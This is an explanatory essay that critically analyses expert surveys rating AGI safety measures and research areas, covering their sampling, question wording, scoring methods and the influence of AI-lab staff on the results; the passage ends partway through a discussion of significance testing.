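# Structured expert elicitation for rating AGI safety measures

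## What does it mean to rate the promise of a safety measure, and why ask experts?

Structured expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgements by a fixed, documented procedure for choosing the people, asking the questions and combining the answers. Health agencies and food-safety regulators use it when they have to decide before the data are available. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which clinicians estimated the long-term survival of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after a new cell therapy, because the existing study covered only a shorter period.

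People who make decisions about advanced AI are in a similar position, with less information. Many of those decisions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses "AGI lab" for companies whose stated goal is to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also uses the term for companies that do similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta.

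A safety measure is any technical, organisational or legal step meant to reduce harm from advanced AI. The nearest term in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is "risk mitigation", which covers anything that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm but excludes merely transferring risk. By that definition, an insurance policy would not qualify by itself, because it only moves the cost of an accident to someone else.

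Safety measures might work in quite different ways. In a third-party model audit, outsiders examine a model (a trained AI system) before its release and judge its safety. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) add in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* that the auditors would need enough access to test the model properly, such as the ability to train it further. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower, checking whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as manipulating people. An incident-reporting duty requires a lab to tell the authorities, and perhaps other labs, about accidents and near misses. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, hoping to give firmer assurance that it has certain safety properties. Under a pause rule, a lab stops developing a model once it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

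Of these measures, only the pause stops anything by itself. An audit reduces harm only if somebody acts on its findings by fixing, restricting or withholding the model. Interpretability research has to succeed before anyone can use it at all. So a person who rates an audit is also guessing what people will do with its findings.

### Why direct evidence is thin

Nobody can look up how much any of these five measures reduces risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), established by the UN General Assembly, also counted dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI systems and found that they rarely come with any measurement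 of their real-world effect.

Researchers know something about individual technical safeguards because they can test models in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, and that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though still fairly often. Such tests don't show whether a better-behaved model leads to less harm in the world.

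That step is hard to observe because the harms of most concern are rare or have never happened, such as a mass-casualty attack that AI helped to plan, or an AI system that has escaped all human control with no clear way of regaining it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and a measure halves it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95 per cent with the measure and about 90 per cent without it, so ten such years would reveal almost nothing about whether the measure works. Near misses are presumably more common and could provide some of the missing evidence, which is one reason to want a duty to report incidents. But the duty would increase the number of recorded incidents whatever its effect on the real number, so a naive before-and-after count would make it look harmful.

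Labs also deliberately adopt measures in bundles, following the principle of defence-in-depth, so that one safeguard catches what another lets through. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company commitment to apply enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring all at once if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If no attack follows, the reason could be any of these measures or none of them, since perhaps nobody was going to try. Comparing models does not help much either, because the strictest safeguards go to the models that look most dangerous, which makes it hard to separate a safeguard's effect from the danger of the model.

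A medical researcher would deal with this by randomly assigning some labs to audits or pauses and leaving the others alone. Almost no one could run such a trial, because few companies build leading models, developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lab assigned to pause would lose ground to its rivals. A disaster at a lab in the control group would also affect people outside that group.

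Two further obstacles may shrink with time. Companies keep much of the relevant information private, including how they test their models and how well their safeguards work. The laws are also new, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how risk had been affected by the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. They call this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed in the meantime.

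Expert judgement lets people act despite that dilemma, but Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that it should never replace empirical data. They say analysts should use it only when the data are insufficient or unsuitable and there is little opportunity to collect more, and should first work out which data they would have wanted. Most legal and organisational measures for AGI labs seem to meet these conditions. A content filter meets them less clearly, since testers can attack it and count how often it fails.

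Experts offer causal reasoning and comparisons. For example, some of the experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed argued for incident reporting by citing its record in aviation. Such reasoning is weaker evidence than a trial but better than guesswork, and it improves when several people with different experience contribute.

### Four meanings of "promise"

Rating a measure's promise means judging how worthwhile it looks before anyone knows its effect. "Worthwhile" can mean at least four things here, and an expert may rate the same measure differently under each meaning.

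The first is *endorsement*, the view that a lab should adopt the measure. Schuett and colleagues asked for this, using statements such as "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." Agreement can reflect anything the respondent cares about, including whether a pause would help, what its downsides would be and whether it would be fair. The statement also leaves the timing open, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now, and others as meaning when AGI is close.

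*Effectiveness* is how much a measure would reduce risk if people carried it out well. Uuk and colleagues asked whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. They told respondents to assume that the law required the measure, that companies executed it well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This isolates the merit of the idea, but leaves out many of the ways a measure can fail in practice.

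*Feasibility*, or tractability, is whether people can carry out the measure. Respondents to the same survey could mark a measure "not feasible" if they thought scientific or technical understanding was too poor to implement it robustly. A measure can also be infeasible because it has no chance of passing a parliament, even if it is easy to engineer.

Last, *marginal value* is what the next dollar or the next law would add, given what is already in place. Funders and legislators most need to know this, but neither survey included a direct question about it. Uuk and colleagues came closest when they had each expert choose the ten measures that would work best in combination. The order changed somewhat. For example, a ban on high-stakes uses did better as part of a package than when rated alone. But the question didn't specify what each measure would cost or which measures were already in place.

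A hypothetical global off-switch shows how much the four can differ. Tamper-proof hardware in every large AI data centre in the world would let an international inspectorate stop the machines. Suppose that the chance of some catastrophe is 2 per cent, and that a working switch would bring it down to 1 per cent. The switch scores very high on effectiveness but very low on feasibility, because rival states would have to agree to it and then not cheat, and we can assume the chance of that is one in fifty. Endorsement could go either way, since even an expert who is sure the switch would work may oppose it because whoever controls the inspectorate could abuse it.

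The expected benefit is the reduction in risk if the measure works, multiplied by the chance that it gets that far:

(2% − 1%) × 1/50 = 0.02 percentage points.

Now take a dull reporting duty that would lower the same risk only from 2 to 1.9 per cent, but has nine chances in ten of working as planned:

(2% − 1.9%) × 9/10 = 0.09 percentage points.

The reporting duty is worth more than four times as much as the switch, although any panel asked about effectiveness would rank the switch far higher. Considering marginal value can reverse the order again. If most large developers already report their incidents, another reporting law adds little. And if a modest research grant could raise the odds of a working switch from one in fifty to one in ten, it would add 0.08 points, nearly the full value of the reporting duty. These figures are made up, but the reversals do not depend on the exact numbers.

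### Polls, surveys and structured elicitation

An official who wants expert opinion can easily get it through an informal poll, such as a show of hands at a workshop or a few calls to people they already know. In such a poll, nobody decides beforehand who counts as an expert or exactly what the question is, and a senior participant can sway the others.

A one-off survey is more careful. The researchers fix the questions and the list of people, and each person answers once, alone. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts and heard from 51, who took a median of 11 minutes to respond to as many as 50 statements. Like Uuk and colleagues, they used a Likert scale, an ordered set of usually five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers often turn the answers into numbers, here from −2 to 2, and average them. But a mean of 1 can come from a group in which everyone somewhat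 agrees, or from one in which half strongly agree and half are neutral. Strong agreement also doesn't imply a large effect, because an expert can be quite certain that a measure would reduce risk only a little.

Structured elicitation follows a protocol for the whole exercise, written before the work starts. The panel is the group of experts whose judgements the organisers collect. Pooling means combining several experts' estimates into one. The simplest way to pool is to take an average that weights every expert equally, so estimates of 10, 20 and 60 per cent pool to 30 per cent.

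Specialists define the term more narrowly than this. For Soares and colleagues, structured elicitation turns what experts know about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution, which describes how likely different values are. Hanea and colleagues require more than one expert, no unstructured round-table discussion, and questions whose answers somebody could in principle verify. An endorsement rating fails that last test, however carefully the organisers collect it, because no observation could show that "labs should commission audits" is true. Effectiveness and technical feasibility are, at least in principle, matters of fact. Much of what is treated as expert evidence on AI safety measures is therefore a record of what experts favour, which is useful to know but cannot be right or wrong in the way that a forecast can.

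A protocol also guards against bias. Soares and colleagues distinguish cognitive biases, which come from mishandling information (sticking too close to the first number one hears, for example), from motivational bias, which arises because the expert has something to gain or lose from the answer. Motivational bias is awkward for AGI safety because lab staff are the best-informed experts on some questions, but their employers would bear the cost of many of the measures under discussion. Lab staff are well informed because they can see internal systems more capable than anything available to the public. Other experts have a stake too, since an auditor gains from mandatory audits and an interpretability researcher from grants for interpretability.

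Three methods recur in this field, and each adds something to a one-off survey. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make a private estimate, join a guided discussion, and then make a second private estimate. The analyst pools the second estimates mathematically. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and those who do better on these questions get more weight in the pool.

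## What have one-off expert surveys found?

Three surveys have asked specialists to rate long lists of AI safety measures. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked what AGI labs should do, and later surveys have built on theirs. In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked which measures would reduce harm. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to ask researchers which areas of technical research a funder should back.

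| | Schuett and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 92 | 303 | 515 |
| People who answered | 51 | 76 | 53 |
| Items on the list | 50 practices for AGI labs | 27 measures, each against four risks | 105 areas of technical research |
| What respondents judged | Whether labs should adopt the practice | Whether the measure, well executed, would reduce the risk | How important the area is, and what $10 million would achieve |
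| Highest-rated item | Risk assessment before release | Incident reporting | Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow |

### Near-unanimity in 2023

Schuett and colleagues chose sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and role, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. The 50 practices came from what labs were already doing or had announced, proposals in the literature and conversations with colleagues. Respondents had to rate 30 of the practices and could skip the other 20, each of which was rated by 36 to 39 people.

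A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The mean rating across all 50 practices was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2, and only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 ratings indicated disagreement. Risk assessment before a model's release had the highest mean rating, 1.90, and 47 of the 51 respondents strongly agreed with it. Dangerous-capability evaluations followed at 1.88, then third-party model audits and restrictions on how people may use a model, both at 1.80. Red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to expose its weaknesses, scored 1.76.

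Scores this close to the ceiling are not much use for ranking. The standard error, a rough measure of how much a mean would vary with a different sample of respondents, is between 0.05 and 0.09 for those five practices, and the gap between the first and the fifth is only 0.14. The scale also can't capture large differences in benefit, because an expert who thinks risk assessments do ten times as much good as red teaming can only answer "strongly agree" to both.

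The five lowest-rated measures still had positive mean scores. Respondents gave the lowest score to labs notifying each other before they deploy a powerful model (0.44), followed by a rule against deploying models much more capable than any existing one (0.64), letting rival labs' researchers scrutinise a model before release (0.72), notifying the people whom a model will harm (0.89) and notifying a government (0.90). Only 16 of the 38 people who considered notification between labs agreed with it, while 11 were neutral and 6 didn't know. Four of the five statements were optional, so their scores come from the smaller group that continued past the compulsory ones.

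Wording probably explains part of the difference in support between the most and least popular statements. Several popular statements contain a word that makes them awkward to disagree with, such as those saying labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions or take "adequate" measures against espionage. The unpopular statements mostly describe a specific action with an obvious drawback, such as holding back a model because it is too far ahead of its competitors. Audits are an exception, because commissioning one is also a specific action and costs money, yet the practice scored 1.80.

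Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract framing raised agreement, but call the result "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find practices with broad support so that others could work out the details later. That is a fair defence if the results are used by a standards body deciding where to begin, but the results are less useful for choosing between two practices or learning how strict a rule the experts would accept.

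A single phrase sometimes seems to have affected the answers. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to a statement about enterprise risk management (a system for handling risk across a whole organisation), and Schuett and colleagues say this was because they didn't explain the term in accessible language.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), an unnamed evaluator for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, warned that safety-minded people may be over-represented in the sample. The evaluator also found it hard to infer from abstract agreement what would happen in practice, since respondents were not asked whether they would still support audits or red teaming if these seriously delayed a product. Pacchiardi and Reinstein, who organised this evaluation and a second one, report in *Evaluation Summary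 and Metrics* (2025) that both evaluators nonetheless rated the paper highly. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

The second evaluator objected that some statements came from the labs' own current or planned practices, and that lab staff, who made up about half the respondents, then approved them. The results partly support this objection. Red teaming, already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, scored 1.76. A board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team scored 1.39, 1.38 and 1.29, and as far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, the labs had none of the three. But 1.29 is still strong support, so drawing statements from lab practices can't explain the high scores overall.

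The evaluators also thought that the paper claimed too much from its consensus. Schuett and colleagues conclude that labs need to improve their risk management, but this is difficult to infer from the ratings alone. The 51 respondents judged what labs should do, but weren't asked what labs were doing. The conclusion also depends on a premise about actual practice, which Schuett and colleagues based on their reading of public statements and which may well have been true in 2023.

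### Effectiveness if everything goes well

An expert survey can only rank the measures on its list. Respondents to the 2023 survey proposed 50 practices that were not on its list, including protection for whistleblowers. Uuk and colleagues included whistleblower protection in their survey a year later, and between 66 and 75 per cent of their experts, depending on the risk, agreed that it would be effective. It was also one of the measures the experts chose most often for a package.

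Uuk and colleagues began with 37 measures and cut them to 27 with the help of a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California. Before the workshop, 15 attendees rated how effective each measure would be over the next five years. The highest-rated measure was to set risk thresholds and halt development and deployment if a model crosses one. The second was to move a large share of staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Neither came first in the main survey, in which more than 60 per cent of respondents worked on something other than AI safety. The reordering could be due to the different respondents, the different question or the small number of workshop raters, and it is hard to say which.

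In the main survey, 76 people finished the questionnaire and another 29 gave up partway. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent (six people) of those who finished. The survey asked every expert to rate every measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. A specialist in discrimination could therefore be rating how much an audit reduces nuclear risk, although they could always answer "I don't know".

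Three measures did best overall:

- **Incident reporting**, combined with the sharing of security information: 70 to 91 per cent agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk, depending on which risk they were considering.
- **Risk assessment before deployment**: 70 to 86 per cent.
- **Third-party audits before deployment**: 62 to 87 per cent.

The range of agreement on each measure matters as much as the measure's rank. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs had the agreement of 84 per cent of experts for one risk and 51 per cent for another. Commenting on risk assessments, several experts said that concrete dangers, such as an attack on infrastructure, are easier to test for than a gradual effect on democracy. A single score for how promising a measure is would average out the differences between risks, so a regulator worried about one particular risk should want the separate figures.

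The experts also each chose the ten measures that they thought would work best together. Nearly two-thirds included third-party audits. Uuk and colleagues then named eight priority measures, all of which more than 40 per cent of respondents had picked and more than half considered effective against every risk. Forty per cent sounds like a reasonable bar until one works out what blind guessing would give. Someone who picks ten measures at random out of 27 includes any given measure with a probability of

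10 ÷ 27 = 37%.

So the selection threshold was barely above chance, though the result for audits was far above it. The respondents also probably didn't compare packages. There are more than eight million ways to choose ten measures from 27, and the natural shortcut is to tick one's ten favourites. That would mostly ignore how the measures interact, such as whether whistleblower protection adds anything once auditors are already inside the company. Uuk and colleagues accept that some differences between the individual ratings and the packages may come from inconsistent answers to a long questionnaire.

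The feasibility figures from Uuk and colleagues are less solid than they look. At most 9 per cent of respondents chose "not feasible" for any of the 27 measures, and Uuk and colleagues describe all the others as judging the measure technically feasible, including those who answered "neutral" or "I don't know". The written comments were much more doubtful, though only 24 people commented on feasibility. Some of them questioned whether a developer can assess a model's risks before training it, when nobody can forecast its abilities well.

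Respondents were told to assume good execution and a competent regulator, yet many of their comments concerned the failures they were supposed to assume away. Experts warned that a company's own risk assessment would favour deployment, that auditors lacked standard methods, and that the volume of incident reports might overwhelm whoever received them. If these worries also lowered the ratings, the percentages reflect both the merit of an idea and the odds of carrying it out, in unknown proportions. If respondents set the worries aside, the percentages overstate what a real law would achieve. Uuk and colleagues concede that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures, and they warn against taking agreement about effectiveness as support for adoption.

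Experts' support for a measure can differ widely from their ratings of its effectiveness, as it did for know-your-customer screening, in which a company checks who its customers are before giving them access to a powerful model. In the 2023 survey, none of the 38 people who rated this measure disagreed that labs should do it. In the later survey, it scored relatively low on effectiveness, few experts included it in their ten, and more of them called it infeasible than any other measure. The surveys had different groups of respondents, so the different questions may not explain the different results. Still, an expert can easily believe that a measure is worth adopting and also that it won't do much.

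The two surveys had similar findings on audits and risk assessments, but they are not independent. Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel, who all agreed to be named, answered both. The overlap may be larger, since 18 respondents to the first survey and 19 to the second are not named. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI helped write both papers, and many of the second survey's 27 measures drew on the first survey's list of 50. Such overlap is expected in a small field, but it means the similar findings deserve less weight than they would if they came from two separate groups of experts.

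### Importance multiplied by tractability

The IAPS survey's questions come closest to what a funder wants to know. O'Brien and colleagues had respondents rate two statements about each research area on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

Experts rated an area's *importance* by how strongly they agreed that solving its core challenges, and putting the solutions into use, "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. They rated *tractability* by how strongly they agreed that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's challenges. An area's promise is its mean importance score multiplied by its mean tractability score, and can range from 1 to 25.

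The area with the highest promise score (21.25) was "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which is research into predicting what new abilities models will gain as developers make them larger. The next three were tests of whether models can help with CBRN weapons (20.22), tests for deception and scheming (20.19), and the monitoring of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision (19.70). Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds came last. Respondents rated ways of detecting danger soon above ways of understanding models in general.

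Few people stand behind any one of these numbers. The 53 respondents produced 546 assessments, or about five for each area. In the leading area, four people rated tractability and only three rated importance, all of whom answered 5:

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25.

Had one of the three answered "agree" (4) instead of "strongly agree", the mean importance would be 4.67 and the promise

4.67 × 4.25 ≈ 19.8,

which would put the area third. Had that person been neutral (3), the result would be

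4.33 × 4.25 ≈ 18.4,

or sixth place. One person's mood on one afternoon could decide which research area a funder reads about first. The area now in sixth place, detecting hidden capabilities, had 16 raters. If one of them lowered an importance score by a point, its promise would fall by less than 0.3 and it would drop a single place. O'Brien and colleagues left out areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, and they tell readers to treat the results as directional. Even so, a ranking to two decimal places invites more confidence than that.

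More respondents would not cure a second problem, which lies in the multiplication. Likert answers are ordinal: "strongly agree" is higher than "agree", but nothing fixes how much higher. Numbering them 1 to 5 is a convention, and numbering them 0 to 4 would preserve the same order. The products, however, depend on the choice. Research on how language models reason scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, while research on evaluation methods scored about 4.14 and 4.20. On the published scale the reasoning research wins, by 17.5 to 17.4. Subtract one from every answer and the order flips:

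4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00, against 3.14 × 3.20 ≈ 10.06.

No respondent has changed their mind. The margin is tiny, but the effect is systematic, because counting from zero penalizes areas more when they are strong in one respect and weak in the other.

Multiplication made sense for the off-switch, where a reduction in risk times a probability gave an expected benefit, but the product of two agreement scores is not an expected value. The scale also compresses large differences. A project that everyone considers hopeless still gets 1 out of 5 for tractability, so it keeps a fifth of the score it would have if everyone were sure of progress, even though its real chance might be one in a thousand. The product is best seen as a rule of thumb that favours areas that do reasonably well on both questions, which may be good enough for drawing up a shortlist.

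The definitions also affect the ranking, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Controlling access to a model's internal files scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. Many of the areas with the widest gap between the two scores are in security engineering, where $10 million doesn't buy much. The order might be quite different if the question had specified $500 million over ten years. A government with a large budget should probably look first at the areas that ranked low because of their tractability scores.

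Respondents chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated only the areas within them. O'Brien and colleagues had recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose papers they cited as examples of each area, so many respondents were presumably judging the value of their own line of work. Experts who have spent years on a problem know it well, but they are also unlikely to think that it doesn't matter. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that if everyone rated their own field, any favouritism would be roughly equal across fields and cancel out. That might be true, but they could not check because the survey was anonymous.

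Some respondents certainly resisted the temptation to overrate their own field. The three who rated research on optimisation, part of the theory of deep learning, gave it an average importance of just 2. This suggests they were honest, but it makes fields harder to compare. No common set of judges rated all the areas, so two equally useful areas may have received different scores because one group of raters was more modest than the other. O'Brien and colleagues also report, as a headline finding, that 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable. This is less striking given that most researchers would say the same about something in a field they had chosen.

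The survey is still useful for comparing approaches within a field, such as interpretability. Work on testing and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, and its raters agreed unusually closely. Work on mapping the features and circuits inside a model ranked 60th, with some of the sharpest disagreement in the survey. A funder who had asked only whether interpretability was promising would have missed this difference. Only six to eight people rated each approach, so the contrast is a reason to ask the two camps for their arguments before moving any money.

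Of the 105 areas, 29 are unranked because too few people rated them. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Tools for auditing AI systems fall under accountability, so the survey has no score for research that would support one of the most popular measures in the other two surveys. These gaps reflect who answered the survey, not low ratings. The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a smaller error. O'Brien and colleagues set a minimum of 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 fall below it on tractability, while two areas further down the full table meet it and are left out.

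### From ratings to legal duties

Most of the practices in Schuett and colleagues' survey were voluntary when it was run. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, as Uuk and colleagues recount, 16 leading AI companies promised safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. American states have since written several of the survey's highly rated practices into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publishing and reporting duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

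These laws change how the old ratings can be used. An expert who endorsed incident reporting in 2023 was comparing it with voluntary reporting, but the question now is how much a further duty would add to the existing ones. The laws don't show that the experts were right, because a legislature can adopt a measure that turns out to do nothing.

Legislators also had to settle details that the surveys left open. Respondents rated audits of individual models before release, whereas an annual audit of a developer might miss a model that the company releases a month after the audit. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. An expert could strongly agree that labs should report incidents and have no view on which deadline is better.

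## How much did lab staff move the GovAI ratings?

About half of the people who answered the 2023 GovAI survey worked at some of the companies that these laws regulate. If lab staff answered differently from everyone else, the results depend on how many of them replied. Schuett and colleagues published average ratings for each sector, so one can estimate the results without lab staff. The overall level of agreement would hardly change, but a few practices would move up or down a lot. The groups are so small, though, that chance could explain much of this movement.

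### Who answered

Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49 per cent) said they worked at an AGI lab. Schuett and colleagues also give a figure of 43.9 per cent, which they get by dividing 25 by the 57 answers they received, since some people named more than one sector. Thirteen respondents said they worked in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and non-profits). Three preferred not to name a sector, and nobody said they worked in government.

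Adding up the ratings in the appendix shows that lab staff gave about 53 per cent of those on compulsory statements and 62 per cent of those on the 20 optional ones. Their share rose because they were more likely to carry on past the compulsory statements. For example, 22 of the 25 lab staff rated the optional statement about having a plan for security incidents, but only 14 of the 22 other respondents in the comparison did. (Schuett and colleagues left four people out of the comparison, apparently the three who named no sector and one who answered "other".) As a result, lab staff were a clear majority of the raters for four of the five lowest-scoring practices.

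Schuett and colleagues used purposive sampling, choosing people for their knowledge rather than at random, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. They admit that they leaned towards people they knew, and there was probably some self-selection too, since 41 of the 92 people invited did not respond. They report the sectors of those who responded but not of those they invited, so it is unclear whether the labs were so well represented because they received more invitations or because their staff were more likely to reply.

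The respondents may not have formed their views independently, either. While the survey was open, its organisers held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited, on how labs could create and implement such practices. They reminded the 21 people who attended to fill in the survey. Anyone who did so afterwards had already heard some of the other experts' opinions.

"Lab staff" is also a narrower group than the term suggests. *New Survey*, a blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues about the results, lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Twelve are affiliated with labs, 11 with Google DeepMind and one with Anthropic. The unnamed respondents may have been more varied, but the average rating from lab staff could largely reflect the views of one company's employees. Lab staff were also included because they knew about AGI safety and governance, so their answers are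 weak evidence of what a lab's executives or product managers would accept.

The other respondents were not a neutral comparison group either. The named ones include a researcher at GovAI itself, two people from the funder Open Philanthropy and one from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If the sample had too many safety-minded people, as an evaluator for The Unjournal suspected, dropping the lab staff would not fix that. Schuett and colleagues suggest that later surveys should add people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

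### The overall average

Schuett and colleagues report a mean rating of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, on the scale from −2 to 2. Weighting these means by the number of people in each group gives

(25 × 1.54 + 13 × 1.36 + 13 × 1.16) ÷ 51 ≈ 1.40,

which is close to the published mean of 1.39 for the whole survey. (The three groups happen to add up to 51, although some people belong to two of them and a few to none.) If each sector counts equally, however many people it has, the result is

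(1.54 + 1.36 + 1.16) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.35,

and if the labs are left out altogether, it is

(1.36 + 1.16) ÷ 2 = 1.26.

Removing lab staff, who make up almost half of the respondents, lowers the mean by 0.14 on a scale that spans four points. The mean for the remaining respondents is still between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". No weighting of the three sectors could bring the overall mean below 1.16, the mean for academia. If the agreement is too high to be informative, lab staff are not the main reason.

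In their blog post, Schuett and colleagues drew attention to the small gap that did exist, remarking that the experts closest to the technology seemed to agree with the practices most. But it is doubtful that there was any gap. The appendix to the paper gives each sector's mean for each of the 50 practices, and averaging those 50 figures produces quite different results:

| | Mean reported in the text | Average of the 50 means in the appendix |
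|---|---|---|
| AGI labs | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Civil society | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Academia | 1.16 | 1.45 |

In the appendix figures, academics agreed slightly more than lab staff did. Fewer people rated the optional practices, which could affect this comparison. Weighting each practice by the number of people who rated it gives a mean of 1.44 for both lab staff and everyone else.

People who belong to two sectors may explain part of the discrepancy. Schuett and colleagues count 13 academics in the text and 11 in the tables, apparently because the tables assign each person to a single group. But the two extra people would have needed an average rating of about −0.4 to lower the academics' mean from 1.45 to 1.16, which would be very unusual in a survey where fewer than one rating in twenty expressed disagreement. Double counting doesn't explain the discrepancy in the labs' figure, since the text and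 the tables both count 25 lab staff.

The appendix figures are probably more reliable than those in the text, because they match the ones Schuett and colleagues quote when discussing individual practices. In the appendix, excluding lab staff changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. Even with the figures in the text, the change is only 0.14, so lab staff did not create the appearance of broad agreement.

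### Individual practices

Lab staff shifted the ratings of individual practices, but these shifts roughly cancel out in the average over 50 practices. The table gives the mean rating for seven practices, including some with large gaps between lab staff and everyone else, and one (audits) with almost no gap.

| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society | All outside labs | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
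| Notify a government before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.61 |
| Let rival labs' researchers scrutinise models before release | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
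| Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.80 |

Excluding lab staff raises support for notifying a government from 0.90 to 1.23 and lowers support for scrutiny between labs from 0.72 to 0.25. Weighting the three sectors equally changes the ratings less, to 1.00 and 0.57.

The published ranking puts notifying a government and scrutiny between labs at 46th and 48th out of 50, but it doesn't show how much lab staff and the other experts disagreed about them. Notifying a government was the least popular of all 50 practices among lab staff, while scrutiny between labs was the least popular among everyone else. Each group rated the other's least favourite considerably higher. This matters to a legislator considering a notification law, because most of the reluctance came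 from people at the companies that would have to notify the government.

The pause rule moves furthest in the ranking. Outside the labs it ties for first place with dangerous-capability evaluations, but among lab staff it comes 30th. Lab staff still scored it 1.36, which is above "somewhat agree". Scores are so crowded near the top of the scale that a difference of about half a point can move a practice 29 places. The share of lab staff in the sample therefore matters more for picking a top five than for finding out whether experts approve of a practice.

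Most of the top-rated measures depend less on lab staff for their high ratings. Risk assessment before release scored 1.96 among lab staff and 1.82 among the others, dangerous-capability evaluations 1.92 and 1.91, and red teaming 1.76 and 1.73. An official who wanted to require any of these, or audits, would find strong support even without the lab staff's answers.

Lab staff were less supportive than others of pausing, of registering their training runs with a government, and of having an internal audit team that reports directly to the board (1.12 against 1.55). These gaps could reflect self-interest, with lab staff marking down measures that would constrain their employers.

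Other results point the opposite way. Letting a competitor's researchers examine an unreleased model could expose valuable secrets, yet lab staff supported this much more than other respondents did. They also gave more support to a rule that could stop their own company from deploying its best model, to publishing the results of internal risk assessments (1.65 against 1.17), and to rigorous background checks on senior executives and key employees (1.62 against 1.17).

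Self-interest may have played a part, but it predicts only some of the gaps. A wish to keep governments out would explain why lab staff were less keen on notification and registration, but not why they were less keen on pausing, which a lab can do by itself. It also fits poorly with their answers on incident reporting. Lab staff supported reporting accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors" and other labs as strongly as everyone else did, at 1.71 against 1.68. A respondent's own interests may also differ from the employer's, since a safety researcher might enjoy examining a rival's model even if the company's lawyers would hate it.

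### Could the differences be chance?

Schuett and colleagues tested every practice for differences between sectors and found none that were statistically significant. They used chi-squared tests, which compare how many people in each group gave each answer with how many would be expected to if the groups did not differ. They also corrected for the number of tests, because a researcher who runs 50 tests will usually find a few "significant" results by luck.

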